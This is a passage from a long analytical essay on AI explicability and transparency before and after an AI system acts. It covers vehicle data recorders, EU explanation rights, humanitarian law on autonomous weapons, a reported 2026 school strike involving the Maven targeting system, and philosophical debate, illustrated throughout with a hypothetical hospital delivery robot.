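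The problem is worse for heavy vehicles. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles*, OICA and CLEPA (2026), which represent vehicle makers and their suppliers, argue that several existing triggers don't reliably indicate a crash. They say sudden deceleration, for example, is too sensitive a trigger if the recorder has to keep the data for months. These organisations have an interest in less demanding rules, but the objection is reasonable, since a lorry in city traffic may brake hard many times a week. They favour a trigger linked to a detected collision. The hospital robot hit nothing, so such a recorder would have had no data about its encounter with the trolley.

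Other details remain unsettled. As of February 2026, experts had not agreed on fire-resistant storage, according to notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*. They had also put off deciding what event data recorders should do in automated vehicles, where they may overlap with data storage systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that governments and industry still disagreed in June about how often recorders should take readings, and that experts have asked for permission to draft amendments to the new driverless rules.

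### What can an inspector check?

Nearly all of the most precisely specified duties concern records or the presence of a feature. An inspector can count the seconds of video in a vehicle's recorder, check that a lender has kept six months of logs, or confirm that a robot has a manual. Precise duties can still be insufficient, as the collision with the cyclist-sized weight shows. The threshold of 8 kilometres per hour was a choice, and it determines which fatal collisions are recorded.

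Duties to explain depend much more on judgement. Whether an explanation is "clear and meaningful", "sufficiently transparent" or "clear and unambiguous" depends on the reader, and it would be a mistake to replace these terms with a required number of words or factors. Regulators could make compliance easier to check without prescribing what an explanation must contain. For example, a lender could show its explanation to 100 refused applicants and ask each whether a slightly different application would succeed. If most got it wrong, the explanation would be hard to call meaningful. None of the rules described here requires such a test.

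Faithfulness gets even less attention. The CJEU requires the company to explain the principles it "actually applied", and IEEE's definition requires honesty, but neither provides a method for telling a true explanation from one that is only plausible. To test an explanation of a neural network's output, as the investigator did with the white blanket, an authority would need access to the model. The power to obtain supposed trade secrets is therefore important for testing explanations as well as for settling disputes about secrecy.

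The law is fairly specific about which organisation is answerable, but less specific about the consequences. The AI Act divides duties between provider and deployer and backs them with fines. Since the 2026 amendments, companies that the EU's AI Office supervises can also be fined for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. That rule would fit conduct like Cruise's omission of the dragging. A new EU product liability directive covers software and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. If an injured person has a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

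The patient on the trolley reached the scanner late but unhurt, so even that directive does not help. The hospital might never have looked at the log if the ward manager hadn't complained.

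## What should be known before and after an autonomous weapon is used?

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems that armies use solely for military purposes. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to weapons instead. It has no rule about opaque AI, but under it people are expected to foresee what a weapon will do and to investigate when an attack goes wrong.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. By that definition, militaries have had them for decades. Some guns on warships fire at anything that approaches with the speed and heading of a missile, and some missiles fly towards radar signals. An operator may be able to override the weapon, but not if it reacts within a second or has flown out of radio contact. People then have to know whatever they need to prevent a wrongful attack before activating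 or launching the weapon.

### What the law requires at each stage

*Algorithmic fog of war*, a paper on opaque AI and humanitarian law, examines what people must do before, during and after a weapon's use.

| Person | Legal task | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons reviewer | Decide whether the law prohibits the weapon in some or all circumstances | How reliably it distinguishes military from civilian targets, and in what conditions it fails |
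| Commander | Attack only military targets, take feasible precautions, and avoid excessive civilian harm | How it will probably behave at this place and time, including against enemy countermeasures |
| Investigator | Find the cause, prevent a repetition, and identify who should face discipline or trial | What the weapon sensed and did, why, and what its users knew beforehand |

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A weapon can pass only if it can be aimed at a military target, though it doesn't have to be perfect. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because nobody could direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. Reviewers can approve a weapon on conditions, such as use only at sea, which then become instructions for commanders.

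Commanders depend on what designers and reviewers tell them about a weapon. During the Iraq war, a Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. A main cause was that its designers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so the operators didn't know about them. According to *Algorithmic fog of war*, it is probably enough for a commander in the field to know how the weapon responds to different inputs, without studying its algorithm.

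The investigator's task is harder, partly because the weapon may have destroyed itself and its log. Even with the log, investigators can struggle to establish what anyone intended. The paper compares this problem to the case of Coscia, an American trader who used an algorithm to place false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for that function. If the algorithm had learned by itself that false orders were profitable, his intent would have been much harder to prove. Similarly, the International Criminal Court generally requires that a defendant knew the result would follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who knows nothing about how a weapon works therefore has a defence, so the weapon's opacity can protect the people who chose to use it.

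The paper concludes that fully opaque weapons, which offer no interpretability, are inconsistent with states' obligations, though in places it says only that they "could" violate the law. A state might reply that it tested its neural network on thousands of cases, stopped it from learning any further, and will use it only against warships on the open sea. This is a good answer for the reviewer and the commander, who mainly need predictability, which doesn't require intelligibility. But an investigator can't learn from test records why a particular attack went wrong or whether 500 other weapons with the same software will repeat the mistake. Even then, the state could comply by withdrawing all 500, which would be expensive but lawful.

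### Should the law prohibit weapons that nobody can explain?

In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, the advocacy group Article 36 calls for a new legal requirement of explicability, meaning intelligibility that supports accountability. Its argument starts from the severity of the harm that weapons do. If people can't understand how a weapon functions, they will struggle to predict what it will do or to hold anyone accountable for it. The requirement would prohibit some ways of functioning altogether, give weapons reviewers a standard to apply, and help courts judge how people used the permitted systems.

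Article 36 cites civilian law as a precedent, but it is only a partial one because the EU's rights to an explanation don't prohibit a lender from using a neural network.

A general prohibition would also cover opaque systems that pose little danger to civilians. In simulated dogfights in US trials, AI pilots reliably beat human pilots. The AI pilots' manoeuvres were probably opaque even to the systems' designers, but an AI pilot in a close fight with an enemy jet is unlikely to mistake a civilian for its target. A more sensible rule would require explicability only of the functions that identify targets. Even this rule would be difficult to apply, because a weapon may use the same perception software to steer and to identify targets.

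### Explanations or experience?

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024), the source of the dogfight example, argues that explainable AI matters little to the people who use weapons. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and most of the rest contain AI simple enough to understand. If an opaque weapon is out of contact, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. An explanation given beforehand would have to cover every combination of angle, temperature and light in which the weapon might encounter an object, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete.

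An operator who can still intervene has little time to read an explanation. Explanations can also mislead. In an example Wood takes from Cynthia Rudin, an image classifier produced almost the same heatmap to show why a picture might be a Siberian husky and why it might be a flute. Armies might also come to treat explainability as a formality and give operators less training on each system.

Wood would prefer handlers to know their weapons the way soldiers know combat dogs. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but its handler can usually predict what it will do and recognise when it may misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, and thinks a written guide to them would not help a stranger much.

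The comparison is persuasive for a drone that flies with the same crew for months, but weaker for a weapon that explodes on its first mission, because its handler can only have watched other copies. A software update can also change every copy overnight, leaving the handler with experience of only the old version.

Wood's main case is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. He attributes the shootdown to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication, not to opacity. That seems right, but the case also shows why records are needed. The navy's inquiry used the ship's recorded data to establish that the airliner had been climbing, although crew members had reported that it was descending.

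Wood accepts that explanations help engineers design weapons and find faults after a failure. *Algorithmic fog of war* also recommends doing most interpretability work during development, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. But Wood underrates how useful an incomplete explanation can be to a commander. If she is told that a weapon recognises tanks by their shape on radar, engine noise and weight, and so may attack bulldozers, she learns where not to send it, even though the explanation omits nearly everything about the software.

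### Limits set before launch

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) uses a similar anti-tank weapon to argue that people can control a weapon they cannot supervise. They can choose its range and explosives, restrict it to one area and one hour, and specify what it may attack. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", where people set the rules, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. He thinks control over the policy is enough. Some campaigners have demanded a rule that people must directly control each attack, which would prohibit missile defences that have to fire by themselves.

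An example with invented numbers shows how effective such limits can be. Suppose the weapon attacks 90% of the tanks it encounters and 30% of the bulldozers. By day it would encounter five tanks and 20 bulldozers, so the commander should expect it to attack 4.5 tanks and six bulldozers on average. At night it would encounter five tanks and one bulldozer, so she should expect it to attack 4.5 tanks and 0.3 bulldozers. Waiting until dark reduces the expected number of mistaken attacks by 95% without requiring anyone to understand the software better.

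But the calculation depends on her knowing who is in the area. If daytime shelling has driven the construction crews to work at night, the expected number of bulldozers attacked could be six again. Requiring two sensors to agree would reduce mistaken attacks. If each sensor mistakes 30% of bulldozers for tanks and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 9% of them. But a microphone and a ground-vibration sensor will be wrong together more often than that, because a bulldozer is both loud and heavy.

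According to Wood, a commander who knows the risk to bulldozers and launches the weapon anyway remains responsible, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that may contain civilians. This is a plausible account of moral responsibility, but a commander who expected 0.3 mistaken attacks might escape conviction for a war crime because she did not know that one would occur. The situation also has more time to change during a six-hour patrol than during the flight of a grenade. Wood agrees that precautions must increase with distance and time, but doesn't say how many hours are too many. He also assumes that armies act in good faith and that weapons don't keep learning in the field.

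### Authorising actions in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a procedure for setting such limits. It resembles an advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. A commander would rehearse missions in simulation with lawyers, technical experts and experienced operators. They would slow down the simulation for a cyber defence system that reacts in milliseconds, and speed it up for an underwater drone that does almost nothing for weeks, so that people could follow the decisions. The commander would then sign an "advance control directive".

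The directive would describe the weapon, the terrain and weather in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out and the legal rules. It would distinguish the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised. It would also specify what the weapon must record for later review.

An investigation after an attack can depend on what information was available before it. Suppose an autonomous anti-tank weapon destroys a bulldozer. If the weapon's log places the bulldozer outside the permitted area, the investigator should examine the navigation system and its manufacturer. If the bulldozer was inside the area, the investigator can ask why the commander drew the boundary there and what the commander had been told about civilian traffic. Devitt argues that a commander who received misleading or partial information cannot bear full moral responsibility,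 just as a badly informed patient cannot give valid consent. Responsibility may then move to whoever prepared the briefing.

The best argument against the idea comes from Devitt herself, who reports a wealth of evidence that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change in ways nobody planned for. War is at least as unpredictable, and an enemy will deliberately create situations that the directive doesn't cover. Her answer is that an autonomous system, unlike a patient, can be confined to a few authorised actions and will not change its mind. That works for two of her examples, a robot searching a collapsed mine and a torpedo aimed at one ship. It is less reassuring for a weapon that has to adapt in a city, where a directive strict enough to be predictable may make the weapon useless.

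### What NATO and the Pentagon promise

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, one of which is that AI should be "traceable". Under this principle, relevant staff should understand the technology and how it is developed and operated, and data sources, design procedures and documentation should be open to audit. In October 2021, NATO adopted a principle of "explainability and traceability", which requires AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, with the help of review and validation procedures.

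The American principle is broader than its name suggests, because it requires both records and staff who understand the system. NATO's principle mentions explainability but does not specify who must understand the system. Neither requires a log of each attack or an explanation of why a weapon selected a particular target. The United States and NATO cover responsibility in separate principles, whereas explicability includes it.

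Unlike hospitals, armies also have a reason to limit transparency. An account that helps a commander predict a weapon's behavior would help an enemy evade or deceive it.

NATO kept its principles when it revised its AI strategy in 2024, but the status of the American principle from 2020 is less clear in 2026. Wood, whose paper appeared online in November 2025, still cites a 2023 US directive under which autonomous weapons must be "readily understandable to trained operators". But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 emphasised speed and sought models without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. Even if the 2020 principle formally remains in place, it may have less influence.

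### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. Reported deaths range from about 150 to 175, including about 120 children.

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the US military used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence. It is a planning tool that people operate, not an autonomous weapon, so people could have intervened before the strike, and the public still doesn't know why they didn't.

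In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described a Pentagon report that attributed the strike to a US "targeting error". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* suggested that reviewers may have had outdated information, which would have given them little reason to doubt that the site was military, even though satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. As with the hospital robot's map, accurate information existed but may not have reached the people making the decision.

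Later reports suggest that some people had noticed the problem. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe* (LampLighter, 2026), a post on a news-sharing site, relays a report that colleagues missed an analyst's remark and that intelligence systems were not connected to one another.

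In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises the review's findings as flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Its headline gives AI as the only cause, whereas Semafor's sources blame people. Both explanations could be partly right if analysts accepted what Maven displayed without checking it.

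Wood warns about this risk in systems that advise people. He thinks decision-support software can easily change from a tool that extends a person's will into one to which people hand over their judgement. The user of an autonomous weapon has to think about the target before launch, whereas decision-support software recommends a target before the user has thought about it. In his view, a person who merely approves the machine's choices does not meaningfully control them.

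The pace of the campaign may have encouraged this. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Former officials told him that the systems largely worked as programmed but that people may have been unable to keep up. But speed alone doesn't explain why nobody caught the mistake. About 42 analysts working around the clock could have spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets in one day, and they could have done much of the work for a fixed building before the war.

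Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly included Anthropic's Claude at the time, though heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot like Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in selecting the target. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). A record of what Maven sent to Claude and what Claude returned could show what role Claude played, if any, but the public doesn't know whether one exists.

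The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. O'Connor reports that it had still not released its findings by November 26. An adequate public account would include the date of the images, whether Maven displayed that date, which office approved the target, and what happened to the warnings. None of this requires explaining a neural network, and much of it could probably be published without revealing how Maven works.

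### The rules that governments have agreed to draft

After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

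The experts' 2025 draft, which Wood quotes, would require a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". This partly meets Article 36's proposal, but it gives the people a weapon harms no right to an explanation. Rules limited to autonomous weapons might not cover Maven, because people chose the targets in Minab.

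## Can explicability supply both kinds of transparency?

The experts drafting rules for autonomous weapons list predictability, traceability and explainability separately, while Article 36 would make explicability a single legal requirement. A single requirement would be simpler, but it would have to cover both what a commander needs to know before an attack and what an investigator needs to find out afterwards. Outside the military, AI ethicists have had similar hopes for explicability since 2018.

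### Why the committee added a fifth principle

*AI4People* reports the work of a committee of 12 experts chaired by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The committee compared six published statements of AI ethics, which contained 47 principles in total. Much of this fitted the four principles that bioethicists commonly use: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. But all six documents also referred to understanding how AI systems make decisions and holding somebody to account for them. The documents used various terms for this, such as "transparency" and "intelligibility", which the committee combined under the name "explicability".

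In medicine it is usually clear who is the doctor and who is the patient. With AI, the committee wrote, a small fraction of humanity designs systems that change the lives of nearly everyone else, and at best only experts can see how those systems work. It therefore regarded explicability as a principle that makes the other four achievable. People who want AI to do good and avoid harm have to understand what good and harm it is doing. To make an informed choice about delegating a decision, people need "knowledge of how AI would act instead of us". Justice requires somebody to answer for a bad outcome, which takes some understanding of why it happened.

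These reasons concern transparency both before and after a system acts, though the paper doesn't sort them by time. Before the system acts, people decide whether to delegate to it, so autonomy requires ex ante transparency. Nobody can answer for a bad outcome until it has happened, so justice requires ex post transparency. If explicability enables all four of the other principles, it has to provide both kinds. But its definition consists of two short questions: "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?"

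### The EU experts' version

The High-Level Expert Group on AI made explicability one of the four principles in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) and did not include doing good as a separate principle. Cortese, Cozman and colleagues (2022) quote the group's definition in full in *Should explainability be a fifth ethical principle in AI ethics?*. Under that definition, organisations should be open about their processes and about what a system can do and what it is for. They should also, as far as possible, be able to explain its decisions to the people directly or indirectly affected.

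The EU group's version differs from the committee's mainly in its treatment of black boxes. The group accepts that it is not always possible to explain why such a system produced a particular output. In those cases it would accept other "explicability measures", such as traceability, auditability and openness about the system's capabilities, if the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. The degree of explicability needed depends on the context and on how serious a mistake would be. A hospital robot that recognises trolleys with an unreadable neural network but keeps excellent logs might therefore pass the EU group's test, though it would fail the committee's.

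This is realistic, but a log can't do everything an explanation does. The same passage warns that without such information, "a decision cannot be duly contested". Suppose a lender uses a black box to refuse someone a loan and logs everything. The applicant can check the log and object if it records her income wrongly. But if the figures are right, she can't contest how the model weighed them, because nobody knows how it did.

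The passage also treats traceability only as a substitute for explanation, as if an explainable system needed no records. The guidelines correct this elsewhere by requiring traceability as part of transparency. PANELFIT's *Transparency* quotes their statement that the transparency requirement is "closely linked with the principle of explicability". Accountability is a separate requirement. The EU group therefore did not rely on explicability alone when it turned its principles into requirements.

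Williams and colleagues separate records from explanations more clearly. They put transparency, intelligibility, explainability and accountability in a sequence, each building on the ones before. Traceability is outside the sequence because it concerns how people document all four. In their scheme, a log is evidence for an explanation but can't replace it.

### Four versions of the hospital robot

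Suppose the hospital tries out four delivery robots. One uses a neural network to choose its routes and recognise obstacles, and the other three follow a page of printed rules.

| Robot | Can people follow what it did? | Do they understand it? | Does anyone answer for it? | Can they predict its next move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, full log | Yes | No | Yes | Often, from its track record |
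| Printed rules, no log | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Printed rules, full log, nobody in charge | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
| Printed rules, full log, works in a crowded lobby | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only on average |

The investigator can replay every second of the neural-network robot's journey and still not know why it took a patient for a linen cart.

The robot without a log is easy to understand. Its rules are to take the quickest open corridor and to give way to patients but not to carts. After it delays a patient, the investigator can infer that it either had an outdated map or misjudged how long each corridor would take. Both explanations fit the rules, and she can't tell which is correct.

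She can write a complete and accurate report on the robot with nobody in charge. But the supplier has gone bankrupt, the IT department says the estates department runs the robot, and the estates department says IT bought it. Nobody has to reply to the patient or change the setting that caused the delay.

In the lobby, people cross the robot's path at random, one every five seconds on average. The robot sets off only when it can see that nobody will cross for the next ten seconds. It has a chance of *e*⁻², or about 14%, of finding such a gap at once. On average it waits 22 seconds, and about one time in 18 it lets at least 20 people pass first. A porter who knows the rule can work all this out, but he still can't tell whether the robot in front of him will set off now or in a minute.

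### Does explicability require information at both times?

There is a good case that it does, because each of the committee's questions makes sense both before a delivery and after it.

| | Before the delivery | After the patient arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| How does it work? | When does it leave the main corridor, and what does it give way to? | Why did it take the side corridor and then wait there? |
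| Who is responsible for the way it works? | Who approved it for this floor, and who can change its settings? | Who has to explain the delay and prevent another? |

After the incident, "how does it work?" is probably a question about the particular decision rather than the system in general, which a good manual could explain. The committee recommends that individuals be able to obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making ...", especially after unwanted consequences. "Process" is slightly ambiguous, much like the wording in EU data protection law that lawyers argued over. But a general description would hardly support the committee's argument about justice, which depends on understanding why a particular outcome arose.

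Accountability can also apply before an action, although people usually associate it with blame. Williams and colleagues quote a definition that requires an accountable party to inform others about past *or future* actions. Under this definition, the ward manager could make the supplier justify next month's software update as well as last week's delay.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes a related argument by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. She thinks people have a right to informed self-advocacy, which means being able to plan how to navigate a system of rules and, afterwards, to get its mistakes corrected. They need information at both stages.

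Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, go further and derive the need for a later explanation from the earlier one. A customer who gives informed consent lets a company use her data on the basis of an explanation. With machine learning, that explanation is bound to be incomplete, because the model adapts to new data and the company may find unforeseen uses for hers. Her consent must therefore rest partly on trust that the company will behave properly when something unexpected happens. If the company is ready to explain itself later, she has some evidence that it deserves this trust.

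Kim and Routledge conclude that a customer has a right to two kinds of explanation. If a company harms or wrongs her, she can demand a remedial explanation. Their example is a couple who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. The husband got a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Even if nothing has gone wrong, a customer can ask for an updating explanation of what the company has done with her data, because her earlier trust in the company may no longer be reasonable.

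The argument is persuasive for customers but weak for bystanders. The patient on the trolley never consented to anything the robot did. Kim and Routledge concede that where consent is unnecessary, a right to an explanation loses much of its basis. His claim to an explanation would have to rest instead on the delay he suffered.

### Which decisions need an explanation, and who should get it?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks that the need for an explanation depends on the harm a decision can do, whether a person or a machine makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself if she hits her brother, but not if she suddenly starts dancing. In his view, ethicists are wrong to require that all AI be explicable, because this would deprive people of useful systems whose decisions need no explanation.

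One of Robbins's examples is an algorithm that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins argues that it cannot cause harm, because if it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it. That is true only if operators keep listening as carefully as before. An operator who relaxes because the algorithm has found nothing may miss a case she would otherwise have caught. Cortese and colleagues ask which applications people can easily classify as low-risk, and Robbins admits that it would be very hard to establish that an algorithm poses no risk.

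He is right that decisions differ, but this makes records more important. The delivery robot might turn left hundreds of times a week, and nearly all of these turns are harmless. Nobody knows which turn will need an explanation until something happens, such as a trolley coming the other way. The hospital therefore has to record every turn, even if it explains only the ones that matter.

The "catch" in Robbins's title is that people can judge an explanation only if they know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that if they already know this, they can program those considerations directly and don't need machine learning. Like Rudin's case for readable models, this argument is strong for credit scoring but weaker for camera images. An engineer knows that the colour of the blanket should make no difference, but can't write a rule that finds a patient in a million pixels. People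 can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones and say how to combine them.

Robbins also thinks that explanations should go to the person who uses the algorithm, so that this person can accept, challenge or overrule the result. A refused loan applicant might learn that her debts were too high for her income, but she wouldn't know whether they were high enough to justify a refusal.

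In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) replies that Robbins has identified only one of explicability's two purposes. People who make decisions with an algorithm need explanations to stay in control of those decisions, and the people affected need them so that their trust is warranted. Even if an explanation isn't enough for the applicant to judge her refusal herself, she needs it to show to an adviser who could.

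Cheon also has an answer to the objection about harmless systems. Explicability is a prima facie duty, which holds unless something more important outweighs it, and it applies only where the use of an algorithm is morally significant. Developers, the organisations that adopt their systems, and regulators share the duty. Greater accuracy, urgency, privacy or fairness can outweigh it. (Cheon discusses only systems that assess people, so it isn't obvious that the duty covers a robot choosing a corridor.)

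These exceptions don't apply equally before and after an action, which is a reason not to treat explicability as a single duty. An emergency system may have no time to explain what it is about to do, but its operators can still explain the action the next day. Privacy often causes difficulty afterwards. The hospital can tell everyone how its robot responds to trolleys, but to explain one encounter it may have to show pictures of a patient. An organisation with a good reason to withhold one kind of transparency should usually still have to provide the other.

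### What an explicable robot can still lack

Two of the hospital's four robots meet the committee's definition but still leave people without information they need. The robot without a log is intelligible and its supplier is accountable for it, but the investigator can't reconstruct what it did. The robot in the lobby is also intelligible and has someone accountable for it, but the porter can't tell what it will do next. Neither of the committee's questions requires anyone to keep a record or predict the next action.

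The best reply is that accountability already implies keeping records. Felzmann and colleagues adopt a definition from political science under which an accountable supplier owes an explanation. A supplier who can't say why the robot turned can only guess, so anyone who takes accountability seriously has to install a recorder.

This is right but incomplete, because a supplier can answer for harm in other ways. It could promise to pay for every delay its robot causes, whatever the reason. The patient would then be compensated without anyone learning what happened. The supplier might find it cheaper to pay a few small claims than to keep a log that could expose a fault in every robot it has sold.

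Timing is another difficulty, because people ask for the explanation after the event, when it is too late to start recording. Even a supplier who accepts the duty in advance can't tell from the principle whether to store sensor readings every two seconds or every tenth of a second, or whether to keep them for a week or a year. Engineers and regulators have to settle these details, which affect an investigator's chances of explaining the event.

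Naming a responsible party is also only part of accountability, which Williams and colleagues break down into six questions: who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, why, and how. The committee's question, "who is responsible for the way it works?", covers little more than the first. It was clear that Cruise was responsible for its car, but the company still left the dragging out of its report to the federal regulator.

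The problem with ex ante transparency is that the committee's argument about autonomy concerns how AI would act, while its definition concerns how AI works. In the lobby, people know exactly how the robot works but don't know how it will act.

If the committee closed this gap by calling a system intelligible only if people can predict it, no robot in a crowd would be explicable, however simple its rules, because its movements depend on where people walk. Explicable plans, in the robot planners' sense, might make the robot less surprising, but they wouldn't tell the porter when the crowd will thin out. Requiring suppliers to say how far people can predict a system would be more sensible. A porter in a hurry who is told that the robot "waits about 22 seconds on average, and sometimes over a minute" can choose another route.

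### Is explicability a principle at all?

Cortese and colleagues agree that explainability is important but deny that it is an ethical principle. They follow the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, for whom a principle is a general norm that guides conduct, such as avoiding harm. Explainability is different because people want it for the sake of such norms. For example, the most basic rule of justice is that equals deserve equal treatment, and it is hard to check whether a lender follows this rule if nobody can explain how the lender decides. But they can imagine an unexplainable model that violates no ethical requirement, so they don't think explanations must always be required.

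Ursin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about medical imaging in *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology*. They argued that explicability may not need to be a separate principle if the four older principles already cover what it requires.

A defender can reply that the older principles aren't ultimate either. They sit between moral theories and bedside decisions, so that people who disagree about theory can still agree about what to do. Explicability could similarly connect technical questions about what engineers can explain with moral questions about who deserves an explanation. It would then be a principle even though its value depends on what it makes possible.

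Much of this dispute is about the word "principle", but it has practical consequences. If explicability has no value of its own, organisations can do without it whenever they can satisfy the other principles without it. For example, Buijsman describes the philosopher Maya Krishnan's argument that auditors don't need an explanation of a model to detect discrimination, because they can compare the system's results for different groups.

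On the other hand, Cortese and colleagues' approach makes it easier to work out what information people need and when. Ward staff deciding whether to allow the robot on their floor need a forecast of its behaviour, including the forecast's limits, so that they can choose freely and prevent harm. A patient with a complaint needs to know what happened that afternoon so that he can seek justice. Reasoning from these purposes leads directly to a forecast and a log, neither of which follows from asking how the robot works and who is responsible.

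### Can proven reliability replace explanation?

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently reliable system doesn't need to be explainable. Buijsman discusses Alex John London's version of this view for medicine. Doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work, and people are not very good at explaining their own decisions, so London sees no reason to expect more from AI. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because that system is explainable, some patients' diseases will go undetected. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* also recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from the systems.

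The comparison with people is not quite fair. A doctor may be unable to say exactly why she suspected pneumonia, but others can examine her training, the guidelines she works under and what her colleagues would have done. That evidence makes her decision easier to understand than a neural network's, even if she explains it poorly.

Cheon accepts that a pill needs no explanation if trials have shown it to be safe and effective and people know when to take it. But trust involves more than expecting a correct result. Job applicants also expect a fair process and an employer who considers their interests, and an accuracy figure can't show that they got either.

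A system with high overall accuracy can also have a serious weakness. Suppose the robot encounters 10,000 trolleys, of which 100 have white blankets. It misidentifies 33 of those 100 and none of the others, so it is right 99.67% of the time, but a patient under a white blanket has a 33% chance of being mistaken for laundry. The hospital can easily measure this error rate once somebody suspects that white blankets cause errors, but people may suspect this only after investigating a single incident. Explaining one action afterwards can therefore correct what people believed about the system beforehand.

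Buijsman's main objection is that an accurate system doesn't necessarily lead to accurate decisions. In one experiment he describes, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Those who worked alone were right 55.5% of the time, and those helped by an AI system that was 86% accurate did no better, at 53.9%, because they usually stuck to their own answer when the system's was different. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

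These results count against relying on accuracy alone, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that standard explanation methods have brought little or no improvement in such tests. In a few studies, explanations designed for a specific task did reduce excessive reliance by making the system's answer easier to check. He also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, nobody can object to it on the basis of outcomes. The remaining objections concern people's ability to plan their lives and contest decisions about them. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024) reviewed the arguments for healthcare in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* and found no clear agreement.

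Buijsman proposes using opaque systems in roles where a person can explain the final decision without explaining the AI. Something similar would work for the robot. Its neural network could still classify objects, but a simple rule would make the robot back out of a narrow corridor for anything large, whether patient or laundry. Staff could predict this and the investigator could explain it, as long as the sensors detected the object. However, the robot would sometimes reverse unnecessarily for linen carts.

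### When the robot and the porter wait for each other

Human-machine integration, in which people and machines carry out one task together and depend on each other's actions, makes both of the committee's questions harder to answer. In the side corridor, the robot waited for a linen cart to reverse while the porter waited for the robot to move. The robot's mistake about the trolley explains only part of the 47 seconds they waited. The rest depended on what the porter expected the robot to do, so an answer to "how does it work?" has to cover the robot and the porter together.

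The porter therefore needs to know beforehand what the robot's designers expect of him, for example that anyone with a cart will back out. A manual that covers only the robot's movements could leave this out. Afterwards, the investigator needs to know what the porter did and what he could see on the robot's panel, but the robot's log may not contain this information.

Responsibility for the delay is also divided between the supplier and the hospital. The supplier chose the setting that kept the old map in use, and its software mistook the patient for laundry. The hospital approved the robot for a narrow corridor and may never have told the porter that he could push it aside. Each can truthfully say the other contributed to the delay. In its proposals for redress, *AI4People* calls for a clear and comprehensive allocation of accountability to people and organisations. The hospital can do this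 before the first delivery by naming in the contract who is accountable for the map, the recognition software and the porters' training, and by giving all of them access to the log.
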